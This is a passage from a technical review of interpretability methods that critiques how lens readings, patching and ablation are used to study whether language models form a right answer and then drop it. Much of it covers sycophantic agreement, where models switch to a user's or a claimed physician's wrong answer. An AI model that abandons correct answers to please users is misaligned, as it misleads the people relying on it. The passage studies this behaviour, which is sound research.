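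Researchers can remove most of the problem by choosing a layer on one set of questions and reporting its accuracy on another, which brings the accuracy of guessing back to 25%. They can measure the remaining effect with a randomised control. They shuffle the answer key, so that they mark each question against another question's answer, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for a good layer. Any accuracy they get with the shuffled key comes from the search or from a lens that favours certain options.

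Choosing the best layer in hindsight inflates accuracy less when one layer is chosen for a whole dataset than when one is chosen for each question. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a factual question would be correct. Their main comparison uses the best layer for the classifiers that used the residual stream directly, although they also plotted the AUROC for every layer. Their test set had about 1,300 trivia questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. With that error, the best of 32 equally good layers would look about 2.5 points better than it was. The classifier for Llama-3-8B's best layer was 75.9% accurate, compared with 69.9% for always predicting "correct". Choosing the layer in hindsight could explain some of that six-point gain but not all of it.

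Liu and colleagues also found, in all six models they tested, that the non-final layers together predicted correctness better than the final layer alone. These classifiers predict whether the model will be right, not what the right answer is, so the result doesn't show that the middle layers hold better answers than the output does. A middle layer might improve the prediction simply by indicating that the question is about something obscure. The classifier for the non-final layers may also have done better because it had many more inputs. When a classifier could use every layer, the most useful features were measures of uncertainty at the final layer.

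Counting a hit at any layer as a success is safer when a random hit is very unlikely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this rule to test whether the Jacobian lens finds a known unspoken concept, such as "spider" in a question about the animal that spins webs. If the lens ranked a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at random, a given token would appear in the top ten at any of 25 layers at most 0.5% of the time. In a related experiment, the researchers asked a model to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the concept ranked first at any layer or position. In the baseline without that instruction, it almost never did.

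### What a lens can get wrong

The logit lens sometimes fails by producing output that is clearly not a provisional answer. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and Meta's small OPT 125M model, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read.

Bias in the lens is harder to notice. Over a large amount of text, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item, and compared these averages with those of the model's output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is about 75 times the size of the smaller.

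They conclude that such a series of readings can't be treated as beliefs changing in response to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction, because anyone who could predict it could win money by betting against the agent. With a biased lens, the drift is predictable. If the lens is biased towards "positive" in the middle layers and the prompt pushes the output towards "negative", every positive review will appear to start right and end wrong, and every negative review will appear to do the opposite. The average accuracy may therefore look normal even though the changes across layers for individual reviews are artefacts.

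One way to cancel a lens's bias toward particular words is to read two matched prompts with it at the same layer and subtract one result from the other. Another is to use the tuned lens, which has much less bias than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream directions that most affect the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output, so the tuned lens depends on features that the model uses. However, in the experiments on predicting correctness, Liu and colleagues did no better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

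The tuned lens has another fault. It is trained to predict the final output, so it may show an answer that the model has not yet computed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken middle step is "Mars". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the learned constant b_l, which is the same for every prompt.

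This could distort a study of misleading prompts in either direction. If the lens has learned how such prompts usually end, it may show the wrong answer early and hide a right one that had formed. A lens trained on ordinary text could instead show a right answer that never formed. For example, a middle layer might hold "Mars" and "color", which would normally lead to "red", but a false example in the prompt might make the later layers retrieve "blue". The lens would then show "red" followed by "blue". The model would seem to have overridden a right answer, when in fact the false example had biased its retrieval and it had never worked out "red" at any layer.

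### Wrong first, right later

The experiments with false examples test for right middle-layer readings followed by wrong outputs. The opposite also happens. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In many of them, the middle layers leaned towards the wrong answer and later layers corrected it, a pattern Deng calls the wrong-dip.

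The main test set has 278 minimal pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only in something that reverses the answer, such as a "not", and both have the same two candidate answers. An invented example would be "The visitor may enter" and "The visitor may not enter", followed by a question with the answers "yes" and "no". For each layer l, Deng computes

margin(l) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

DiD(l) = margin(l) in the first text − margin(l) in the second

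DiD (difference in differences) is the first text's margin minus the second's, so if the lens adds 3 to "yes" whatever the text, the addition cancels out. If the margins at a middle layer are 3.5 for the first text and 3.9 for the second, the lens gives "yes" for both, but DiD is −0.4, so the layer favours "yes" slightly more where the answer is "no". The size of the dip is the furthest that DiD goes in the opposite direction to its final value, between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers. A dip means that the layer responds to the "not" in the wrong direction, but the lens need not give the wrong answer for either text. Because the measure is a maximum over many layers, it picks up some noise, so comparing dips between items or models is safer than relying on their absolute size.

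Every model's output was right on at least 97% of the pairs, so a test of the answers alone would miss these mistakes.

Deng then tested whether the lens caused the dip. A tuned lens trained on the same kind of text as the test pairs made the dip smaller, but the dip returned with a lens trained on general text. According to Deng, the first lens had learned to predict the correction and so removed the effect it was meant to show. This is plausible, but the second lens may also fit these prompts less well.

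A better check, which needs no lens, is to copy middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. When Deng did this, the transplanted states pushed all 12 Qwen2.5 models towards the wrong answer but barely pushed Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B, the raw logit lens showed a dip of 0.72 while the transplants showed one of 0.023, so nearly all of the apparent dip came from the lens. Comparing model families by their logit-lens curves could therefore be badly misleading.

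However, Llama also shows the effect on another 200 pairs that Deng built about who did what to whom. On these, the transplants gave a dip of 0.29 for Llama and 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 on the original pairs.

Deng tested whether late layers correct the answer by multiplying the contributions of the last 15% of layers by a factor between 0 and 1 and counting how many items changed to the wrong answer.

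| Model and items | Largest-dip third: flipped | Smallest-dip third: flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, who-did-what pairs | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

Deng presents this as causal confirmation, but part of the result follows from the method. With a factor of 0, the vector from 85% of the way through the model goes straight to the final step, which is what the logit lens reads at that depth. That depth is inside the range where Deng measures the dip, so the same reading helps determine both which items have a large dip and which ones flip. Also, about 70% of the who-did-what items with the largest dips stayed right, so for most of them, the layers before the last 15% must already have corrected the answer.

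Permanent damage to the weights gives more independent evidence. When Deng compressed the MLPs in the late layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, items with large dips were three to four times as likely to flip as items with small dips. The same compression in the middle layers showed no clear pattern. But removing half of the MLP channels in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B did affect high-dip items more. The evidence that these items are easily disrupted is therefore stronger than the evidence that only late layers protect them. High-dip items are not especially vulnerable to every kind of damage, since storing the weights at lower precision flipped items with little relation to dip size.

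Models that give the same answers can have very different middle layers. Instruction tuning made the dip larger in Qwen2.5 models from 3 billion parameters up, by about 0.14 to 0.18, but slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B. Deng also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the correct outputs alone raised the dip from 0.230 to 0.378, while adding a penalty for wrong readings in the middle layers lowered it to 0.068. Both versions answered at least 99.6% of a held-out test correctly. Most of the study's other results come from a single training or test run, and nobody seems to have replicated them, so the exact figures are provisional.

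### When an answer takes shape, and in what words

The reading also depends on which words a researcher compares. Deng wrote 96 pairs in more natural language, with answer options labelled A and B, and measured the dip using both the letters and the full phrases they stood for. The dip was around five times as large with the phrases. A middle layer may favour the content of an option well before it favours the letter.

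This may be why multiple-choice readings often stay flat through so many layers. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B showed almost no preference between the two options they compared until after the middle layers, when the preference rose sharply, even if the prompt contained no suggestion. If a model normally settles on a letter that late, a misleading prompt can change the final answer without displacing an earlier one, because no letter is ahead when the misleading content takes effect. Researchers need the curve for the clean prompt to tell whether the misleading prompt displaced an answer or took effect before any letter was ahead.

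Some methods for improving a model's answers even assume that its middle layers are worse than its output. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, is an early example, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They assumed that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so that a word that gains probability on the way to the output is more likely to be correct. DoLa scores each reasonably probable next word by

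score = log(probability at the output) − log(probability at an earlier layer)

For each new word, it picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.

In the invented example from the first section, where a late head outweighs the right label, DoLa would make the error worse. The right label led by 1.0 after layer 16 and trailed by 0.7 at the output, so with layer 16 as the earlier layer, its DoLa score would trail by 1.7. Early exit at layer 16 would give the right label. For an item with a wrong-dip, early exit could give the wrong answer, while DoLa would reinforce the right one. A good result for either method is therefore mainly evidence about the prompts researchers tested, and doesn't establish that middle layers are generally better or worse than the output.

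### Is the Jacobian lens a better reader?

A middle-layer reading does show steps that the model works out without stating them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six kinds of prompt where the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, and the tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for a concept from the residual stream changed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the other lenses' directions.

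*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reproduces the difference in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts replace it.

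But "spiders" is not the model's provisional next word here. At most depths, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual output. Its readings are also noisy in the first third of the layers. Anthropic says the representations this lens picks out are not involved in recalling simple facts. So it may show nothing useful on the simple factual questions that many studies of misleading prompts use.

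Misleading prompts cause a further problem because they usually contain the wrong answer. In two of the three tasks where the researchers asked models to hold something in mind, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to make it appear in the lens on most trials. If a user suggests "Sydney" and the lens shows "Sydney", this may mean only that the model has read the word. The same applies to the right answer when the prompt lists it among the options. The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they relate, so it can't distinguish an answer the model favours from one it is about to reject.

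However, the researchers also tested their readings by intervening. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs a web-spinning animal has and replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much better evidence than the word list because it shows that the later layers used the concept. The method is more reliable for some concepts than others. Swapping one country for another gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping numbers never worked at normal strength.

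### What a claim of overriding needs

A convincing test would start with questions that the model answers correctly when nothing misleads it. Researchers would choose a layer using other questions, then read the model's answer at that layer under both the clean and the misleading prompt. For the misleading prompt, they would count how often the answer was right at that layer but wrong at the output, and how often the reverse happened. Repeating the count with a shuffled answer key would show how many such cases arise by chance. The answers should also be words that the model represents meaningfully at that layer, which may not be true of letters such as A or B.

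These counts would still depend on the lens. A transplant like Deng's can show whether the middle-layer state leads the model to the right answer in a neutral prompt, which a trained probe can't.

The last step is to remove, or ablate, the later components that seem to replace the answer. If the right answer comes back on the same questions, and removing the same number of random components doesn't bring it back, the rest of the model either still contained the answer or could still compute it. The second possibility is less likely when the removed components are late in the model, because few layers remain to compute the answer. Ablation avoids a problem with patching from a clean run, where the patched-in state may itself contain the right answer.

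Halawi and colleagues provide partial evidence from GPT-J. Removing its late attention heads recovered about ten points of accuracy, but those figures are averages, so they don't show whether the questions it newly got right were the ones that had been right at layer 16. Ye and colleagues restored the ordinary sum every time, but they used patching, not ablation.

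## Does a user's wrong opinion displace an answer the model had already reached?

One sentence from a user can change a model's answer, just as forty mislabelled examples can. Researchers call it sycophantic agreement when a model gives up an otherwise correct answer to match what the user says. This is easier to study than false examples because the prompt names a single wrong option and the model has no pattern to infer. Two teams have traced the effect layer by layer, and both describe the right answer as overridden or erased. But their lens readings are at least as consistent with the right answer never forming at the answer position.

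### An opinion before the question

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Four were instruction-tuned (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE), and the others were OPT 6.7B, Falcon 7B and Pythia 6.9B. AAAI, a large AI conference, published the final version in March 2026.

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 academic subjects. In the plain condition, the prompt contained the question and an instruction to reply with one letter. In the opinion condition, the prompt began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option picked at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

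These figures include questions the model would have got wrong anyway. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly will pick the user's wrong option 13% of the time without seeing the user's opinion.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a stricter count, keeping only the MMLU questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options around. A user's wrong opinion flipped Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 32.8% of these questions, even though a question counted as flipped if suggesting any of its three wrong options changed the answer. In Wang and colleagues' data, the same model agreed with the user on 46% to 49% of questions when the user also claimed some level of expertise. The prompts and subjects differ, so the stricter count may explain only part of the gap.

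### The Decision Score

To find where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and converted the logits of the four letters into a Decision Score:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

Here l_x is the logit of option x, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The leading option always scores 1 and the last option 0. In this invented case, the right answer is C and the user suggests B:

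| | A | B (user's) | C (right) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, plain prompt | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision Score | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Logits, with opinion | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision Score | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The right answer's score drops by half even though its logit stays at 4.0. Neither the score nor a logit difference shows which of the two answers moved. The score also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. Dividing every logit by 100 would leave all the scores the same but make the four options almost equally probable.

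In Llama's first ten layers, the scores look similar with and without the opinion, and neither answer is clearly ahead. From around layers 16 to 19 of 32, the right answer scores higher with the plain prompt, but the user's answer scores higher when the prompt includes the opinion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift comes at about layer 22 of 28.

A different kind of measurement gives similar depths. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looks for a direction in the activations that separates questions where the model followed a misleading cue from questions where it did not. This direction separated them best at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

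Wang and colleagues write that, with the opinion in the prompt, Llama "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", and that the opinion prevents such a preference from emerging. By their account, the right answer fails to form, though the paper's title suggests that the model arrives at the truth and then loses it. They still call this an override of learned knowledge, which is reasonable if it means only that the model could have answered correctly without the opinion. An override in that sense is not evidence that a right answer had formed at the answer position and that later layers replaced it.

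### Patching at the last layer

Wang and colleagues also argue for a second stage, in which a deeper change in the model's representations follows the shift in its preference. At each layer, they measured the KL divergence between the lens's output distributions for the plain prompt and the opinion prompt. The divergence was negligible through the early and middle layers and rose sharply near the end, after the layer where the Decision Scores separated.

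The delay could arise because KL divergence, unlike the Decision Score, depends on how much of the whole vocabulary's probability the four letters hold. If they hold 1% of it at a middle layer, and the opinion reverses their order but changes nothing else, the divergence will be a hundredth of what the same reversal would produce if they held all of it. So a single change of preference would show up early in the Decision Score and only later in the divergence, as the letters gain probability.

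Wang and colleagues tested for causation by patching activations at the layer where the divergence peaks. They report this as layer 32 for Llama and layer 27 for Qwen2.5-7B, although elsewhere they put Llama's peak at around layer 23. Copying Llama's state from the plain run into the opinion run cut agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement in the plain run to 47%. They take these results as confirmation that late-layer representations cause the sycophancy.

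But Llama has only 32 layers, and only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the last one. Replacing the state after layer 32 with the other run's state will therefore produce the other run's answer, whatever happened in earlier layers.

The numbers look much like what simply swapping the outputs would produce. The 47% is close to Llama's usual rate of agreement when the prompt contains an opinion. If the 36% means percentage points, agreement fell to about 11%, which is what ordinary errors would produce in a model that gets two thirds of the questions right. The result would have been the same if the opinion had taken effect at layer 2.

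Finding where the change starts requires patching at every layer. When Chen and colleagues did this in Llama, states from the plain run began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, before the lens showed a preference for any letter. The opinion therefore seems to reach the answer position before there is an answer to displace.

### A physician's hint after the options

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen used questions from MedQA, a set drawn from the US medical licensing exam. Below the answer options, they added a misleading hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". Other versions of the prompt attributed the same wrong hint to a chief medical resident, a third-year medical student or a first-year one.

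Wrong hints from the physician lowered accuracy the most. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect weakened with each step down the hierarchy. In Gemma, hints from the chief resident flipped 291 answers, those from the third-year student 117 and those from the first-year student 68.

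Joswin and colleagues compare these accuracies with a baseline of roughly 60%, which can't be right as described. If they kept only the questions that a model had already answered correctly, its baseline is 100% by definition. The 60% looks like accuracy on the full set of questions, and perhaps the other figures are too. The size of the effect depends on which reading is correct:

| Model | Accuracy with physician's hint | Right answers lost, if baseline is 100% | Right answers lost, if baseline is 60% |
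|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 85% | at least 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% | at least 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 66% | at least 43% |

The last column gives minimums because the hint may also have turned some wrong answers into right ones.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an earlier study by two members of the same team, offers a partial check. It used the same medical personas, also put the hint last, and reported accuracy on all the MedQA questions. With the physician's wrong hint, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 39.8%, and its answer stayed the same on 61.8% of questions. Together, these figures imply that the model lost between 36% and 49% of its right answers, which is closer to the last column.

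Llama makes the comparison less reliable. In the earlier study, it scored only 31.3% without a hint, barely above guessing. The physician's hint lowered this by 4.5 points, while a wrong hint from a first-year student raised it by 4.2. Joswin and colleagues report a baseline of about 60% for the same model, so the prompt format must have made a large difference. The ranking of the personas is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

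### Where the wrong letter takes the lead

Joswin and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for a crossover, which they call the peak layer. This is the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's when the model is given the physician's hint. It is layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen3-8B.

Under this definition, the correct letter doesn't have to be ahead before the crossover. If neither letter has noticeable probability through layer 27 and the hinted letter rises at layer 28, layer 28 counts as the crossover.

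Chen and colleagues studied the same Llama and Gemma models and measured when the correct letter first becomes visible with no opinion in the prompt. Its probability among the four letters first exceeded 0.4 at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma. So the hinted letter takes the lead at the same layer where the correct one would normally first appear. The two teams used different questions, and their layer numbers could be off by one, but the results suggest that the correct letter had little room to lead earlier.

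Chen and colleagues also plotted the readings for only the questions where the user's opinion flipped Llama's answer. On average, the correct letter and the user's letter both stay near 25% through layer 16, and then the user's letter rises sharply.

Joswin and colleagues say the correct letter's probability collapses at the crossover, and they use trained probes to argue that the hint erases the right answer. They also report that readings with and without a hint stay close until the crossover. If the correct letter's probability had barely begun to rise by then, most of the "collapse" is how far it falls short of its level in the run without a hint.

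They also suggest that authority affects how strong the override is but not where it happens. Their evidence is that the less senior personas produced no crossover, but that means those personas have no crossover layer to compare with the physician's.

One of their interventions is more informative about timing than Wang and colleagues' patch. For each question that the physician's hint had flipped, they took the difference between the states with and without the hint at the crossover layer and added it to the state without the hint. The sum is the state with the hint, so this is activation patching. It produced the hinted letter on 63% to 82% of the questions. In Llama, the crossover was at layer 17, and nearly half the layers still had to process a prompt that contained no hint. Most of what Llama needed to give the wrong answer was therefore already present at the answer position by that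 layer. Adding the average difference instead worked on at most 7% of questions, no better than a random vector, so the hint's effect on the state depends on the particular question.

### Why the studies disagree about authority

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about expertise. They had users describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in a subject before giving their opinion, and the models' agreement with those opinions barely changed. Wang and colleagues report that it varied by no more than 4.4% for any model. Their table shows 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2 for Pythia, but these differences are still small and have no consistent direction.

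They also rewrote these prompts in the third person, so that the opinion belonged to "they" instead of "I". These are the rates of agreement with the wrong opinion, in percent:

| Model | First person: beginner → advanced | Third person: beginner → advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 → 45.8 | 23.9 → 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 → 39.5 | 23.5 → 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 → 61.9 | 39.5 → 45.5 |
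| OLMoE | 77.9 → 77.8 | 51.4 → 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 → 64.3 | 43.1 → 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 → 58.5 | 45.8 → 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 → 88.1 | 77.0 → 70.6 |

Every model agreed with the user more often when the opinion was written in the first person, at every level of expertise. Wang and colleagues report an average gap of 13.6%, but the average calculated from the full tables is about 16 percentage points.

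Wang and colleagues say less about the third-person results, where expertise does matter. All four instruction-tuned models agreed more often with a third person described as advanced than with one described as a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. This undercuts the claim that models don't encode expertise, since their answers could not have varied with expertise unless they encoded it. Wang and colleagues based that claim on first-person prompts, for which the models' internal states at the last layer overlapped across all three levels of expertise. By that layer, the model has turned its state into a prediction of the next token, so information about the speaker may no longer be visible there.

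Joswin and colleagues offer three explanations for the disagreement. First, their personas hold recognised positions, whereas Wang and colleagues' have general descriptions of competence. Second, their personas' expertise matches the subject of the questions. They say Wang and colleagues paired the two at random, but Wang and colleagues' own description is ambiguous about this. Third, Joswin and colleagues' hints are in the third person, which may be more convincing because any user can claim to be an expert.

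The third explanation has the best support. Wang and colleagues' third-person prompts used the same kind of descriptions and also put the opinion before the question, and expertise still had an effect. That effect was smaller than the effect seen with the physician, so recognised titles may well add to it.

Prompt order is a less likely explanation. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, with the user's opinion after the question. Whether users claimed to be experts changed average accuracy by at most 2 points, so self-declared expertise makes little difference in either order. When the user credited the wrong answer to an outside expert, accuracy was 16 points lower than when the prompt contained no opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a seemingly reliable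 source contradicts the user within the same prompt, models more often side with the source.

The choice of measure probably widens the disagreement. Wang and colleagues count agreement on all questions, including those the model has no good answer to. The model may agree with almost anyone on these questions, which would make the personas look more alike.

The effect of first-person wording is less settled than Wang and colleagues suggest. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which it increased sycophancy, but Seo and colleagues found the outside expert more persuasive than any version of "I think". Only "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" did more harm, with a drop of 29 points. They caution that this wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario in which the model already holds the opinion.

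### Does a hint at the end give the right answer time to form?

Joswin and colleagues put the hint last so that it would act on a model that had already processed the question. This is true of part of the computation, because attention heads copy information only from earlier positions, so the states at the question and the options are identical with or without a later hint. If the model works out the right answer at those positions, the hint can't change it there. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the opinion comes first and can affect everything after it.

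However, the output comes from the final position, which follows both the question and the hint in either format. From the first layer onwards, attention heads at that position can use the hint as easily as the question. Moving the hint to the end may protect a right answer elsewhere in the prompt, but the final position still has no layers in which to form its own answer before the hint can influence it.

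Chen and colleagues tested conversations in which the model first answered correctly, and the user then objected and proposed a wrong answer. All three of their models adopted the wrong answer more often than when the opinion and the question came in a single message. When a model switched, the user's opinion did displace its earlier answer in the ordinary sense. But the model computed its second answer at a new position, where the first was only earlier text that it could attend to. The switch therefore doesn't show that a right answer formed again at the new position before the wrong one replaced it.

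Neither Wang and colleagues nor Joswin and colleagues tried both orders on the same questions, and small changes in layout can affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports multiple-choice tests in which moving the answer-format instruction from the user's objection to the original question made one model give in more often and another less often, though not all of the shifts were statistically significant.

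Neither paper counts the questions on which the right answer led in a middle layer but was not the final answer. Wang and colleagues' curves cover their test questions in general, whether or not the user's opinion changed the model's answer. Joswin and colleagues plotted only questions on which the answer flipped, which is better, but still combined them into one curve.

A curve averaged over all questions can hide cases where the user's opinion overrode an answer the model had already reached. Suppose that, at layer 16, the correct letter has a probability of 0.60 on 20 of 100 flipped questions and 0.15 on the other 80. The average is 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected if all four letters were equally likely, even though the correct letter was clearly ahead on 20 of the questions.

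Both teams also tracked only the answer letters. Deng's results with full phrases suggest that a model might favour "helium" at the answer position before it favours the letter C.

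## Which parts of the model switch the answer?

A lens that compares the four answer letters can miss an influence that doesn't yet favour any of them. To find these influences, Chen and colleagues copied internal states between prompts, first whole layers and then single attention heads. They traced the effect of a user's opinion to a small group of heads that act before the model has settled on a letter. A second team studied persuasive passages and found heads that copy whichever answer option they attend to. In both cases, the model seems to retrieve the wrong answer from the start (biased retrieval) rather than override a right one. The evidence is less clear when the user only asks "Are you sure?", because some heads may then suppress the model's earlier right answer.

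### Three versions of one question

Chen and colleagues built three prompts from each question. In their example the right answer is helium, and the user wrongly suggests hydrogen:

| Prompt | Letter for helium | Letter for hydrogen | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | none | D (right) |
| Opinion | D | B | "B" | B (wrong) |
| Label-swapped | B | D | none | B (right) |

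The model changes its answer from D to B in both the opinion prompt and the label-swapped prompt, but the change is a mistake only in the opinion prompt. A component that matters for both changes is probably part of ordinary answering, while one that matters only for the opinion prompt probably has to do with the opinion.

The questions came from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU. The researchers kept only those on which a wrong opinion flipped a right answer. They saved the residual stream at the last position of the plain prompt, then copied it, one layer at a time, into the run on each of the other two prompts. They measured the effect with a normalised logit difference:

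recovery at layer l = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Δ is the logit of the letter the model chose on the plain prompt (D) minus the logit of the letter it changed to (B). The target is the run that receives the copied state. A recovery of 0 means the patch left Δ unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference.

Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails B by 2 in the opinion run. If D leads by 1 after a patch at layer 14, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. That is enough for the model to answer D again, since any recovery above 1/3 puts D ahead in this example.

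### The opinion arrives before the answer

In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the last-position state from the plain run into the label-swapped run has almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. So before layer 17, that state holds nothing that makes the model answer D. Later heads still have to look up the letter among the options, and in the label-swapped prompt that letter is B. Chen and colleagues call this lookup answer retrieval.

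Copying the same plain state into the opinion run starts to work earlier, at around layer 12. Patching before that fails because later heads bring the opinion in again. From layer 12 onwards, some of those heads have already acted, so the patch erases what they added. In this earlier step, which the researchers call opinion registration, heads add the opinion to the last position's residual stream in a form that the logit lens can't read.

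Between layers 12 and 16, patching the plain state into the opinion run therefore restores the right answer, even though that state does not contain the letter D. The patch works because the plain state lacks the opinion, so the later layers can retrieve the right letter. This removes the usual doubt about patching from a clean run, which is that the patch may simply copy in the answer.

The result therefore suggests that the opinion biases retrieval. The opinion enters several layers before the layer where the right letter would have appeared without it, and the model then retrieves the wrong option.

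The other two models show the same order. Chen and colleagues define the critical layer as the last one where median recovery in the label-swapped run stays below 0.1. It is layer 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B. The result also holds for individual questions, since the patch didn't reach a recovery of 0.5 on any of them up to those layers.

However, the label-swapped prompt can't detect a right answer held as content instead of as a letter. If the plain state at layer 14 already contained "helium", copying it into the label-swapped run would still lead to B, because helium is B there. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of single heads, but not on the whole residual stream, so the model may still hold "helium" early on before the opinion displaces it, though their results make this less likely.

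### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

The researchers next patched the output of one attention head at a time. The heads that mattered fell into two groups. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in the opinion run correlated strongly with its effect in the label-swapped run (0.85). These answer retrieval heads seem to fetch whichever letter the model is about to give. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only in the opinion run.

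Probes supported the division. A classifier could identify the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads' outputs but did poorly at identifying the right one. It could identify the right answer from the retrieval heads' outputs in the plain run, and the wrong answer from their outputs in the opinion run.

In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the switch to the user's answer. The researchers selected test questions on which the model always gave the user's answer, and patching four heads from the plain run cut that rate from 100% to 13.5%. The opinion is spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where patching ten heads left rates of 18.6% and 23.0%.

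The researchers also ablated the opinion heads. Setting a single one to zero had these effects:

| Model | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion | Largest loss of accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8% | 5.3% |

Llama's gain is too large to be explained by damage to the model. Random answers would get only about a quarter of these questions right, and they would also ruin accuracy on prompts without the opinion. The gains for Mistral and Gemma are below a quarter, so for those models the main evidence against damage is the small loss of accuracy on prompts without the opinion. When the researchers removed several heads together, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy without the opinion barely fell. They chose which heads to remove first by how well removing each one alone had worked, apparently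 on the same questions, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

The opinion heads in Llama come before layer 17, unlike the late heads that Halawi and colleagues removed from GPT-J, so nearly half the model remains to retrieve the answer normally after they are removed. The ablation result is therefore consistent with biased retrieval and provides no evidence that the heads were overriding an answer the model had already computed.

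### One set of heads for many kinds of opinion

A head that responds to "I believe the answer is (B)" might only be copying the letter B. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the patching with three other kinds of prompt.

The first variation used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers instead of lettered options. In the second, the model answered correctly, and the user then rejected the answer and proposed a wrong one. In the third, the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, so that hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". In each case, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original experiment. Llama has 544 heads before layer 17, so two random sets of ten would share 0.2 heads on average.

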